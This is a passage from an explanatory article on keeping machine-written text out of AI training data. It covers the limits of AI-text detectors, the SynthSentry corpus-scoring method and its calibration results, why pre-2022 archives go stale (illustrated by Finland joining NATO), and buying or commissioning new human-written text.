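Detectors need no cooperation, but they make errors and respond to style. If a model tidied the prose of a doctor's notes, a detector may correctly flag them, and a filter would then discard observations of a patient. Detectors also miss articles that people write from a chatbot's list, and no test of wording can identify these, because the wording doesn't show how the author came to make the claim. Druck and Smith point out that writers who all rely on Google's top results produce a similar effect without AI, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

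### Testing a whole corpus

A developer may not need a verdict on every page. SynthSentry, by Myakala and colleagues, scores a corpus or a large batch of documents, so that errors about individual documents partly cancel out. It measures the variety of words, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. They should disagree less about machine-written text. The score is the distance between these measurements and those of text known to predate chatbots:

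s = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is the list of their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how much they vary there, both individually and together. If the measurements were unrelated and a corpus was 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the averages, its score would be √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3.

Myakala and colleagues set the threshold for a suspicious score by scoring many batches of clean text and choosing a value that only 5 per cent exceed. In their tests, this worked only when the batches came from a collection separate from the documents that had supplied the averages. Thresholds based on those same 15 documents wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. With a separate collection of 100 documents, the rate was between 4 and 7 per cent in every field.

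The rest of the evidence is preliminary. SynthSentry's scores closely followed the true share of artificial text in 36 small test corpora (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match), but word variety alone did slightly better (0.97). The artificial text consisted of repetitive templates, which are much easier to recognise than a modern chatbot's prose. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared the method with averaging ordinary detectors' scores over a corpus, or tested it on text from several generations of models. At the rate they measured on a single processor core, screening a billion tokens would take 155 to 294 days, although graphics chips would speed this up.

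SynthSentry also depends on the older text still representing how people write. If people adopt chatbots' vocabulary, their new writing may look contaminated even if they wrote every word themselves. Myakala and colleagues warn of a similar risk for non-native speakers and authors of plain-language material, whose limited vocabulary could trigger the filter. Training corpora already contain too little writing of both kinds.

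### What old archives can and cannot anchor

Text from before late 2022 avoids most of these problems because capable chatbots wrote hardly any of it. It still contains some machine-written text, especially in small languages with many machine translations, but its date is better evidence of human authorship than any detector's score. Archives can preserve what people had reported by then, including rare events, and the vocabulary and disagreements of the time. They also provide the human-written samples that developers need to calibrate detectors.

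An archive can't record changes that happen after it closes. Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023. An archive that closed in October 2022 would describe Finland as an applicant but not yet a member, which was correct at the time. A model that learned only from this archive would give the same answer whether or not Finland had since joined, so its answer would not track Finland's present status.

Giving the archive more weight helps limit drift but makes outdated answers more likely. Suppose the archive has 1,000 pages that describe Finland as outside NATO, and developers add 200 newer pages that describe it as a member. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the outdated answer 83 per cent of the time. If developers included the archive three times in the training data and the newer pages once, the figure would rise to 94 per cent. Developers can reduce the error by labelling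 documents with their dates, so that a model can learn that the answer changed. They would still need the newer pages, and at least some of those would have to come from people who followed the events.

### Buying new human text

Developers can pay for newer text. OpenAI has licensed news stories from the Associated Press, and Google has licensed posts from the discussion site Reddit. A news agency's reports can serve as a reference for recent facts because its reporters attend meetings and interview witnesses. Forum posts may contain experiences and opinions that no newspaper prints, but licensing them doesn't guarantee that people wrote them.

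A developer who commissions text can ask for what the corpus lacks, such as residents' accounts of a flood or essays in a small language. When collecting opinions, the developer also has to choose contributors carefully, because a thousand volunteers from one website may hold different views from the wider population. Paid contributors may also use a chatbot to finish sooner, as Schaeffer, Miranda and others suspected their workers of doing. Supervised sessions or recorded interviews would make this harder but cost more per word.

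Recorded conversation is another source, and the podcasts studied by Yakura and colleagues give an idea of how much there is. At 150 words a minute, their 737,083 hours of audio contain about 6.6 billion words, less than 1 per cent of a corpus of a trillion words. Speech like this can serve as a reference for what particular people saw or thought, provided they aren't repeating what a chatbot told them, but it could not replace the web as a source of general knowledge.

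Some human testimony is available only for a limited time. Once the people who lived through a flood have died or forgotten the details, a developer can't buy an account that nobody recorded.
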